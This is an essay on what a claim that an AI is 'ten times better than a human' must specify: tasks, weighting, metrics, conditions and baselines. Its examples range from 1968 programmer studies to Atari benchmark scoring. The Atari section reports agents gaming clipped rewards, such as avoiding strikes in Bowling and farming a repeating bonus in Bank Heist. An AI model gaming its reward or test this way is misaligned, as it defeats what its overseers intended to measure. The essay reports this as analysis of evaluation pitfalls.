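# What a claim that an AI is "10x better than a human" must specify: tasks, metrics, conditions and human baselines

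## What does "10x better than a human" leave unsaid?

"10x better than a human" describes the ratio of an AI system's performance, measured or expected, to a person's. Executives, researchers and journalists use such multipliers for the speed of coding assistants, the safety of self-driving cars and the intelligence of systems that nobody has built yet. Both performances depend on the task, how someone scores the result, and the tools and time available. The human performance also depends on which person is used for the comparison.

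Anyone calculating the ratio therefore has to specify four things first. The task distribution is the set of tasks compared and the weight each one gets. The metric is the quantity used to score performance on a task, e.g. time, cost, error rate or quality. The conditions are the information, tools, time, money, number of attempts and help that each side may use. The baseline population is the group of humans whose performance goes in the denominator, and the human baseline is the result of measuring people from that group on the test tasks.

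One simple way to write the ratio for n tasks, with weights w that add up to one, is

multiplier = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)

Here a₁ is the machine's average score on the first task under its conditions, and h₁ is the baseline population's average score on that task under theirs. If lower scores are better, as with minutes or errors, the fraction is inverted.

In a hypothetical example, an agency's staff translators need 60 minutes to translate a page of a product manual. A translation program takes 6 minutes, including its automatic checks, so it is ten times faster. The variations that follow each change one thing about this comparison but leave the program as it is.

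| What changes | Human | Program | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 |
| Tasks: half the pages are contracts (90 minutes for the human, 30 for the program) | 75 minutes on average | 18 minutes on average | 4.2 |
| Metric: serious errors per 100 pages | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Conditions: the translator may copy from last year's edition of the manual | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 |
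| Baseline population: bilingual office workers without training | 120 minutes | 6 minutes | 20 |

The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 20, and none of these figures is wrong. A manufacturer with a new product and a tight deadline can reasonably use the 10. A law firm worried about mistakes would do better to use the 0.5, but that figure comes from manuals, so the firm would want a count of errors in contracts before deciding.

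### Three claims that share a number

Speakers also differ in what they put in the numerator. Some mean that an AI working alone beats a human working alone, as in Tesla's claim of "10x safer" than a human driver. Others mean that a person who uses AI beats a person who does not. The factor by which AI raises what someone achieves, compared with the same work without it, is usually called uplift. Still others mean that a whole organisation produces more once it has AI, which is uplift for a company rather than a worker.

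The three can differ widely for the same program. Suppose the translator from the example corrects the program's draft, and this takes 30 minutes a page instead of 60. The program alone is still ten times as fast as the translator, but the translator's uplift is 2. If every page also needs 60 minutes of layout and client approval, which the program does not affect, the agency's time per finished page falls from 120 minutes to 90, so its uplift is about 1.3.

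These claims also don't imply one another. A program that makes too many mistakes to work alone may still save an expert hours of typing. Individual workers may speed up while their employer gains nothing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that by 2024 software developers generally expected individual gains, while the speed and stability of their organisations' software delivery were already getting worse.

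Some current claims do not fit neatly into any of the three. IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, warned that teams which use AI effectively could produce up to ten times the output of their colleagues. This compares one team with another, and both may be using AI, so part of the gap could come from the second team using it badly. "Up to" also makes ten the maximum, so a team that gained only 20 percent would not contradict the claim.

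### The ten-times programmer

Software engineers were comparing each other by a factor of ten long before anyone compared AI with humans that way. The comparison goes back to *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, published in January 1968 by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. They worked at System Development Corporation in California, with funding from the Defense Department's research agency, and had set out to compare two ways of using computers. Time-sharing, which was new and expensive, let a programmer sit at a terminal and get answers at once ("online"), whereas under the older arrangement the programmer handed in a job and waited for the result ("offline"). Managers wanted to know whether time-sharing was worth the money.

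Twelve experienced programmers, with seven years of practice on average, took part in the main experiment, and nine trainees took part in a second. Each of the twelve wrote two programs. Algebra had to compute the value of equations that a user typed in, and Maze had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 grid. Six people debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. The experimenters imposed a two-hour wait on every offline run. They measured debugging time, including the waits, from the first clean compilation until the program handled a standard set of test inputs without error.

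Online debugging took fewer hours, but Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between people were perhaps the more important finding in practice. The slowest person needed 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For Maze the ratio was 26 to 1. The lengths of the same twelve people's finished programs differed by only 5 or 6 to 1, so the size of the gap between programmers depended heavily on the metric. The researchers also admitted that they did not know how to choose a "typical" programming problem, since nobody had a classification of programs. The differences led them to call for tests that would detect poor performers, who could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones.

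When Grant and Sackman published a first account of the work in 1967, the computer scientist Butler Lampson questioned their figures in the same journal issue. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, he mainly objected that they had failed to consider what their numbers meant.

In *Programmer Variability*, a letter of July 1981, Dickey looked up the two extreme programmers in the raw data. The one who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, the computer's own low-level code, while the one who took 6 hours had worked online in a high-level language called JTS. The famous ratio therefore reflected differences in how they used the computer and in the kind of programming language, as well as differences between the two people. Three of the twelve programmers had used machine language, and a fourth had learned JTS only for the experiment. Dickey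 excluded these four and concluded that differences between the programmers themselves could account for a range of only about 5 to 1.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, excluded fewer people and arrived at a larger remainder. With the online and offline groups kept apart, the biggest gap was 14 to 1. Without the machine-language programmers it was 9.5 to 1, which is close enough to ten for the popular version to survive. (One could argue that choosing a clumsy language is itself part of being a slow programmer. Prechelt considered this and thought most programmers would call it a different task.)

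Prechelt had a more basic objection to comparing the best person with the worst. With enough participants, that ratio can grow almost without limit, because somebody will always take a little longer. A sturdier measure is to split the group into a slower and a faster half and divide the slower half's median time by the faster half's. Prechelt did this with data on 61 programming and related tasks, covering 614 people in all, and got a typical ratio of about 2 to 1, although writing programs from scratch produced wider gaps than the other tasks. This ratio also needs some caution, because most of the people were computer science students, and in many of the experiments a participant could finish early by handing in worse work. But it is close to the ratio of 1.9 that DeMarco and Lister found in a 1984 field study, in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task.

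These corrections came too late to have much effect. By Dickey's account, a panellist had quoted the ratios at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, and from there they passed into the trade press and then into textbooks. The retellings left out that much of the difference came from the techniques people used, as Shape of Code's *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019) points out. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a widely read book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks put the average ratio between best and worst at about 10 to 1 and inferred that a programmer on $20,000 a year may well be ten times as productive as one on $10,000. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The “10x engineer”* suggests that this may be one of the first appearances of the idea.

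The baseline changed as the claim was repeated. The 1968 experiment compared the best of twelve people with the worst. Brooks compared a well-paid programmer with a lower-paid one, and people who talk about a "10x engineer" today usually mean ten times better than an average colleague, which is a much stronger claim. The tenfold figure still has defenders. In *Origins of 10X*, a reply to the critic Laurent Bossavit, Steve McConnell, head of the consultancy Construx, maintains that research supports tenfold differences among programmers. Construx's summary of the evidence, *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, concedes that the 1968 study had flaws, including that it mixed programming languages.

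Something similar has since happened with the claim that developers finish tasks "55% faster" with GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Many people have repeated the figure, which *Vibe Coding* traces to one two-hour exercise with 95 developers.

### Ten times, or ten thousand times, smarter

Comparisons of programmers at least measured time, but Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has for years applied multipliers to intelligence itself. In February 2017 he told a conference in Barcelona that within three decades a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, according to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. By October 2023 his multiplier had fallen to ten, but the baseline had changed from the average person to all of humanity. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up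 like a mindless goldfish*, reports that he expected AI to reach that level by 2030. A Reuters report that CNN (2023) carried describes the baseline more explicitly as the sum total of all human intelligence.

At a SoftBank shareholders' meeting in June 2024, Son raised the multiple to 10,000. *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) gives the baseline as the most intelligent person on the planet, while Quartz's report on the same meeting gives it only as "humans".

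The 2024 claim of 10,000 times may be smaller than the 2023 claim of 10 times, because their baselines differ. The earlier baseline is the combined intelligence of all humans, and the later one is the most intelligent person. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that intelligence could be added up person by person. Ten times the total for eight billion people would then equal 80 billion average humans. Ten thousand times the most intelligent person would equal that only if this person equalled eight million average people, and on any lower estimate the 2024 claim is smaller.

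Other people at SoftBank have not settled the matter. Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's telephone company, said in an October 2024 speech that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across almost all fields) would have 10 times the intelligence of humanity as a whole, and artificial superintelligence 10,000 times. He added, according to SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024), that humans might then no longer be able to measure intelligence with known methods like IQ tests, which would rule out the unit Son used in 2017.

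Son came closest to an explanation in December 2025, at a meeting with South Korea's president in Seoul. In remarks reported by RTÉ, he said that the human brain and the goldfish brain differ by a factor of 10,000, and that AI would be to humans what humans are to goldfish. He may have meant the number of brain cells, which would give the comparison a unit, but a cell count doesn't measure performance on any task.

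The most recent version of the claim is the least defined. On a podcast of the investment firm Blackstone in October 2026, the host reminded Son of the factor of 10,000. *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Son replied that a thousand times smarter was beyond doubt, however one defined it. Without a metric, no observation could distinguish AI that is 1,000 times smarter from AI that is 10,000 times smarter, though Son may well be right that machines will far surpass people. The factor also cannot hold under every definition, because a person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in an afternoon, and no machine can play it better than that.

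### Two ways to replace "superhuman"

People who don't want to give a figure often call a system "superhuman", or "human-level" if it falls short of that. These words leave the same things unspecified as a multiplier does. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, has a more careful vocabulary. Its article *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* sorts an AI's ability within a single domain into levels, relative to the people who program or operate the AI.

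| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but capable of some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
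| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Computer chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or in ways that people do not understand | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nobody could possibly do better | Checkers as of 2007 |

Anyone using the ladder has to name a domain, and each level has a test that could be run, at least in games. The "efficient" level is especially useful because it links the claim that an AI beats a human to the claim that humans and AI do well together. Once a chess program is efficient in this sense, a grandmaster working with it plays no better than the program alone.

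The levels do not always follow the order of the table. Perfect play at noughts and crosses, for example, is optimal but not superhuman, because people can play perfectly too. Arbital also allows for a system that is strongly superhuman but not efficient, because it has strange weak spots that a human expert can see. In Go, programs far stronger than the best professionals have lost to odd tricks that would not fool a human player. For a related reason, the article advises against the term "human-equivalent", which suggests a machine with a human mixture of talents, but a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic is unlikely.

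Anyone using the ladder still has to say which humans they mean. Its examples switch from a master to a strong amateur at the third level, and a home computer of 1991 would have ranked lower against a master. The ladder also puts levels in order without measuring the gaps between them, so it can't support a "10x" claim, except in a case like arithmetic, where one can count operations per second. "Always wins" doesn't fit work without an opponent, such as translation or nursing.

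Another way to replace "superhuman" is to split it into separate questions. One is how strong the system is, meaning how many people it beats and how good they are. In chess the answer is clear. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, an average serious player has about 1,500 points, the best human a little over 2,800 and the best programs about 3,700. In medicine the answer is less clear. In 2017 researchers compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. It was therefore better than 99 percent of people, since fewer than one in a hundred is a radiologist, and perhaps better than about three quarters of radiologists, though four is a small sample.

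"10x better" also doesn't specify how much effort the result took. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Paid online workers average about 64 percent on the benchmark's evaluation puzzles. But o3 attempted every puzzle 1,024 times before choosing an answer, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a human. If the two sets of puzzles are comparable, o3 was about 1.4 times as good as the workers by score and 600 times as expensive, and a headline about the same run could have used either figure.

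Many claims also need details specific to the activity. In 2019 OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat a world-champion team and won more than 99 percent of its games against the public, but only in a version of the game with a small fraction of the usual characters. Persuasion is even harder to specify. An experiment on a Reddit debating forum found that language models changed readers' minds more often than most human participants did. Whether that makes them superhuman persuaders depends on how long the change of mind lasts, whether readers came to the forum hoping to be argued with, what the models are allowed to invent about themselves, and whether a good salesman would have done better face to face. Most paid jobs are more like persuasion than like chess. They combine many tasks, some of which, such as noticing that a client is unhappy, have no agreed score.

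## On which tasks, and how are they weighted?

Suppose an AI is 20 times as fast as a human on task A and half as fast on task B. The human needs an hour for each, so the AI needs 3 minutes for A and two hours for B. There are at least three ways to turn these results into a single multiplier.

| Calculation | Working | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two ratios | (20 + 0.5) / 2 | 10.25 |
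| Geometric mean of the two ratios | √(20 × 0.5) | 3.16 |
| Ratio of total times | 120 minutes / 123 minutes | 0.98 |

Depending on the calculation, the AI is ten times faster, three times faster or slightly slower.

The ratio of total times is the right figure for someone who needs each task done once. The AI would finish three minutes after the human.

The mean of the ratios is correct if the AI instead spends equal time on each kind of task. In an hour on A it does what would take a human 20 hours, and in an hour on B it does what would take a human half an hour. That makes 20.5 human hours of work in two hours, or 10.25 per hour. In those two hours the AI finishes twenty A's and half of one B, so the 10.25 applies to a workload with forty A's for every B. Anyone who averages the ratios is assuming such a workload, usually without noticing.

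In a geometric mean (multiply n ratios, then take the nth root), "twice as fast" on one task cancels "half as fast" on another. It gives a typical factor when every task counts equally and only proportions matter. It doesn't show how long a job will take, except by coincidence, which here would require a workload of about six A's to each B.

### Normalise first or add first?

Averaging ratios also has an arithmetical defect, because the result depends on whether the human or the AI is the reference. With the AI as the reference, the human is 0.05 times as fast on A and twice as fast on B, which averages 1.025. The same method therefore implies both that the AI is ten times as fast as the human and that the human is slightly faster than the AI.

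Computer engineers faced this problem decades ago, because they rate a new machine by timing it on a set of test programs and dividing each result by that of a reference machine, which is called normalising. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the ordinary mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead. The geometric mean gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference. In the example, the human is 0.316 times as fast as the AI, which is 1 divided by 3.16.

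Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it has no fixed relationship to the time that the work takes. He used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, in which the first program makes up 60 percent of the workload and the second 40 percent. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on the two programs, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 28 for X, 38 for Y and 32 for Z, so Y is the slowest. By the geometric mean, Y is the fastest. (Fleming and Wallace had themselves used the example to show that raw times should be averaged in the ordinary way.)

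Another of Smith's examples produces a tenfold claim that is badly wrong. Computer A runs two programs of equal size in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and computer B runs each of them in 20 seconds. Averaging their speeds in operations per second makes A ten times as fast. But A takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and B takes 40, so B is 25 times as fast overall. A's average speed comes almost entirely from the program it finishes in 1 second.

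Smith advised adding up the times first, weighted to match the real workload, and dividing only at the end. This seems right wherever the results share a unit such as minutes or dollars. It also explains why a huge speedup on one task can save no more than the time that task used to take, a limit known as Amdahl's law. But a chess rating can't be added to a count of translation errors, so a comparison across tasks with no common unit has to normalise each result first, and then the choice of average matters a great deal.

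### Counting every possible task equally

One might try to avoid choosing a workload by giving equal weight to every task there could be. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved what happens then, at least for search problems. In their setting there is a finite set of places to look, each place has a cost, and the aim is to find a place with a low cost. A problem f is one particular assignment of costs to places. An algorithm decides where to look next on the basis of what it has found so far, and never looks in the same place twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of looks m,

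Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible problems f, and d is the list of costs that the algorithm has found after m looks. Any score that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

For example, if three boxes can each hold a coin or be empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens the first box and finds a coin. Four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each hold a coin in two of them, so opening the first box doesn't help the searcher choose between the other two. The same is true whatever the searcher finds and however many boxes there are.

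The consequences are odd. An algorithm that looks for a mountain's summit by walking uphill does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that walks downhill, and wandering at random is as good as either. If a person's way of searching also counts as an algorithm, then the person and the AI tie, and the multiplier is 1 for every AI and every human. (This applies to the number of looks. The theorem does not cover the time each look takes, so a machine could still be quicker.)

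In almost all of those landscapes, though, the height of one spot has nothing to do with the height of the next. Real problems are rarely like that. Changing one street in a delivery route usually changes its length only a little, so a good route is a sensible place to start looking for a better one. Wolpert and Macready agreed that no practical class of problems weights all landscapes equally, and explained that they had chosen the uniform average mainly for theoretical reasons.

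They still considered the theorem relevant to real problems, because structure in a problem helps an algorithm only if the algorithm suits that structure. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric account, an algorithm's average performance depends on how closely it is aligned with the distribution of problems it will meet. An AI can be ten times better than a human on the problems people care about, but that advantage depends on those problems as well as on the AI, so it is little evidence of how the AI would do on others.

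### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to settle the weights once and for all. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. A person counts as an agent too.
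- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example, and guessing coin tosses for money is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
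- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

Because these weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply. The formula also ranks some programs sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions led to rewards would score higher.

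Legg and Hutter did not know, though, what score the formula would give humans. Much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the answer exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, so it proposes an approximation.

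The weights also heavily favour very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, but an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. An environment as complicated as a hospital ward would hardly affect the score, so even an exact score would be little help in judging whether an AI is a better nurse than a human.

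A more fundamental objection is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the language. Formally, K is relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which often doesn't matter. But here K is in the exponent, so those bits become a fixed factor in the weights, which can be enormous. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

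*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. The paper is partly a criticism of Hutter's own definition. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the formula. But one can invent an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the reference machine is then chosen to give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001. Any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999, which makes it about a thousand times as "intelligent" as AIXI. With a related construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

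Leike and Hutter call these rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of what makes a reference machine natural. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. The choice of machine can also limit multipliers. One convention picks the reference machine so that an agent acting at random scores ½. Since no agent can reach 1, no agent could then be even twice as intelligent as the random one.

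If there is no neutral set of weights, the most useful ones come from the work that somebody actually wants done.

### How Atari games produced large multipliers

Researchers had to deal with these problems in practice when they began testing AI on video games. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test since 2013, contains more than 60 games for the Atari console of the 1970s and 1980s. Points in one game have nothing to do with points in another, so adding them up is pointless. From 2015 researchers commonly used the human-normalised score instead:

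human-normalised score = (machine's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100 percent. *Agent57* (2020) lists game-by-game scores for several programs, including Google DeepMind's MuZero. Some of MuZero's results are below, with the normalised scores calculated from them.

| Game | Random play | Average human | MuZero | Human-normalised score |
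|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 143,972 | 277 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 4,549,994 | 275 |
| Asteroids | 719 | 47,389 | 6,785,559 | 145 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 30 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 260 | 1.7 |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,279 | 1.7 |

Over the first fourteen games in alphabetical order, MuZero's mean normalised score is 90 and its median is 68. Assault and Beam Rider alone account for 44 percent of the total used to calculate the mean. Playing Bowling much better would barely change the mean, because a perfect game of 300 points is a normalised score of only 2. The mean therefore gives most weight to games with no limit on points, though nobody decided that those games mattered most.

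The gap between the mean and the median can be much wider. Rainbow, a 2017 program, had a median of about 200 percent and a mean of about 800 percent. One could call it either two or eight times as good as a human, on the same games and compared with the same people.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, thought both figures were misleading. The human in the formula was closer to a beginner than to an expert. They put the world records, which existed for 58 games, through the usual formula and got a median of 4,400 percent and a mean of 99,300 percent. With the records as the human baseline, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2 percent and its mean to 24.1 percent, and it beat the record in only two games.

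They also argued that the median is more informative than the mean, because a few games with extreme scores can dominate the mean. Some of those scores mostly reflect the time limit. In an easy game like Atlantis, the program never dies, so it gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in 5. For games that can go on forever, Toromanoff and colleagues capped the score at 200 percent of the record before taking the mean. However, a program could get much worse at every game in its bottom half without changing the median.

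Some of the low scores had little to do with how hard the games are for humans. During training, Rainbow and similar programs counted any reward above 1 as 1. In Bowling, the program therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because several small rewards counted for more than one large one. In Bank Heist, it found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it repeatedly until time ran out.

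In 2020, Agent57 beat the average human on all 57 games in the standard set. This is a stronger result than a high mean score, which a program can get by scoring millions of points in one game while failing at another. Other researchers adopted the stricter baseline of human world records. *GDI* (2021) normalises scores to those records and caps them at 200 percent. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) count the games in which a program at least equals the record.

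Researchers still use multipliers. The "200x" in the title of *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) means that a newer program, MEME, reached the human baseline with about 1/200 of the practice Agent57 needed. How the two programs compare still depends on the game. After 200 million frames of play, MEME scored twice as much in Asteroids as Agent57 did after 90 billion, but only a sixth as much in Alien.

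Human-normalised scores were still in use in 2025. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) includes an approximation that predicts the median for all 57 games from just three, which saves a lot of computing but can't reveal a failure in the other 54. It also reports the share of games in which a program exceeds each possible score, which is more useful than any average. For the fourteen MuZero games, such a profile would show that the program beat the average human in all of them and was more than ten times as good in eleven, so a reader could see that "10x" doesn't apply to the other three.

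### Who picks the tasks?

The Atari researchers at least shared a fixed list of games. Most claims about AI at work rest on tasks that somebody selected, often because they were easy to score.

MirrorCode, a test of programming ability from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, requires an AI to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The AI gets the documentation and a working copy, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the best systems could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks. If an AI did it in a day, someone could claim it was well over ten times faster, although nobody had timed a human on the task.

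Adamczewski also said that one reason AI does so well here is that the instructions are complete and the system can gauge its progress by comparing its work with the original at any time. A developer whose client wants the website to "feel friendlier" has no such check. The same need for clear scoring limits Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, said the hard part is finding interesting problems whose solutions a program can verify, a requirement he admitted is somewhat unnatural.

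In a 2025 study of how long a task AI agents can complete, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as an environment that changes during the work or the lack of any way to check an answer. Agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks than expected for tasks of that length, but they had been improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The study tested models from early 2025 and before, and the size of the gap may well be different now.

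Task selection can also make an AI look worse than it is. Burnham advised people who build new tests to publish a sample task from the hard end first and, if an AI solves it, to consider working on something else. Tests chosen this way should stay useful for longer, but they contain an unusually large share of what AI can't yet do, so a low score on one would be a poor estimate of how AI compares with people at ordinary work.

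A company selling an AI has an incentive to report the tasks on which it does best. Suppose the company tries its AI on ten tasks that each take a human an hour. The AI is 20 times as fast on three of them and half as fast on the other seven. It is slower overall, taking a little over 14 hours to the human's 10. If the company publishes only the three good results, it can truthfully report a multiplier of 20. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally show the things that work.

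Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, suggests that evaluating a standard should include asking who set it. A criterion is less independent if it comes from a firm that profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make it false. He also examined the claim that current systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definitions, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the one based on economic effects was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so others might reach a different count. Whatever the count, the wording "many cognitive tasks" leaves a claimant free to choose which ones.

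Even a fair selection of tasks can mislead if the AI has already seen them. Suppose people answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, and the AI would too if all the questions were new to it. If 50 of them were in its training data and it remembers the answers, it gets those 50 right plus about 20 of the rest. Its score of about 70 is 1.75 times the human score, even though it is no better than people on new questions. MirrorCode may have a version of this problem, since the source code of many well-known programs is public and could have been in a model's training data.

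Atari programs could take a similar shortcut because the original games were completely predictable. A program could memorise a successful sequence of moves and repeat it without reacting to the screen. To prevent this, researchers introduced "sticky actions", which make the console randomly repeat the previous move. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and two other rules that removed outside help, its median score against the world records fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. They did not test the three changes separately, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from preventing memorisation.

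Tests designed for people have another weakness, even when every question is new. An IQ test contains only a few kinds of puzzle, but people's scores correlate with many of their other abilities, so a small sample of tasks can stand in for a large one. Legg and Hutter pointed out that this correlation need not hold for a machine. A program assembled from separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

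## What is being measured, and can it be ten times greater?

An IQ score would be a poor basis for a multiplier even if the test covered the right tasks. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because an IQ of zero doesn't mean no intelligence. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures have the same problem. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

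In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without changing what they convey.

| Scale | Permitted changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Replace each label with any other | Whether two things are the same | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Which is greater | Places in a race |
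| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Ratios of differences | Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Ratios | Minutes, dollars |

"Ten times" therefore needs a ratio scale. Changing minutes to hours multiplies x and y by the same constant a, so their ratio is still x/y. On an interval scale one may also add a constant b, and the new ratio, (ax + b)/(ay + b), can take almost any value. Statisticians have long argued over whether Stevens's scale types should decide which averages a researcher may use, but settling that argument wouldn't make a ratio meaningful if it changes whenever someone moves the zero.

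### Minutes, IQ points, chess ratings and right answers

A tenfold difference in time or cost is tenfold in any unit. The translation program from the first example is ten times as fast as the translator whether time is measured in minutes or hours, but that figure describes only speed.

IQ scores can't show that an AI is ten times more intelligent than a human, because the average score is an arbitrary choice. The designers of a modern test rank the people in a large sample and assign scores so that they follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they had chosen an average of 1,000 and kept the same standard deviation, people who now score 100 and 130 would score 1,000 and 1,030, and "30 percent more" would become 3 percent. Very high scores also have no human equivalent. If the bell curve held for all eight billion people, the highest IQ in the world would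 be about 195. A computer with an IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, with nobody near that score to compare it with.

Chess ratings are on an interval scale. Dividing the best programs' 3,700 Elo points by the best human's 2,800 is pointless, since one could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. Only the difference d between two ratings matters. It gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

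expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 10/11, so the stronger player can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. One could define "strength" as 10^(rating/400), which makes that player ten times as strong. The best programs would then be well over 100 times as strong as the best human, and the best human around 2,000 times as strong as an average serious player.

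But these are odds, which depend on the format as well as on skill. A player who wins 60 percent of single games, with no draws, has odds of 1.5 to 1. At the same skill level, that player wins a 101-game match about 98 percent of the time, which is odds of nearly 50 to 1.

Accuracy has a true zero, but the multiplier still depends on whether one counts right answers or errors. If a human answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and an AI answers 99, the AI gives 1.1 times as many right answers and makes a tenth as many errors. The number of right answers matters more to a quiz team that earns a point for each one, while the number of errors matters more to a payroll office that has to correct each one by hand.

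On multiple-choice tests, the choice of zero point is also debatable. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge for language models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 32.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 86.4 percent for its GPT-4. GPT-4 gave 2.7 times as many right answers as GPT-2 and made a fifth as many errors. If only points above random guessing count, as in the human-normalised scores for Atari games, GPT-4's score was 8.3 times GPT-2's.

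### Faster, more numerous or better at thinking

People who expect an AI "ten times smarter" than humans may not have any test in mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of intelligence far above the human level. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

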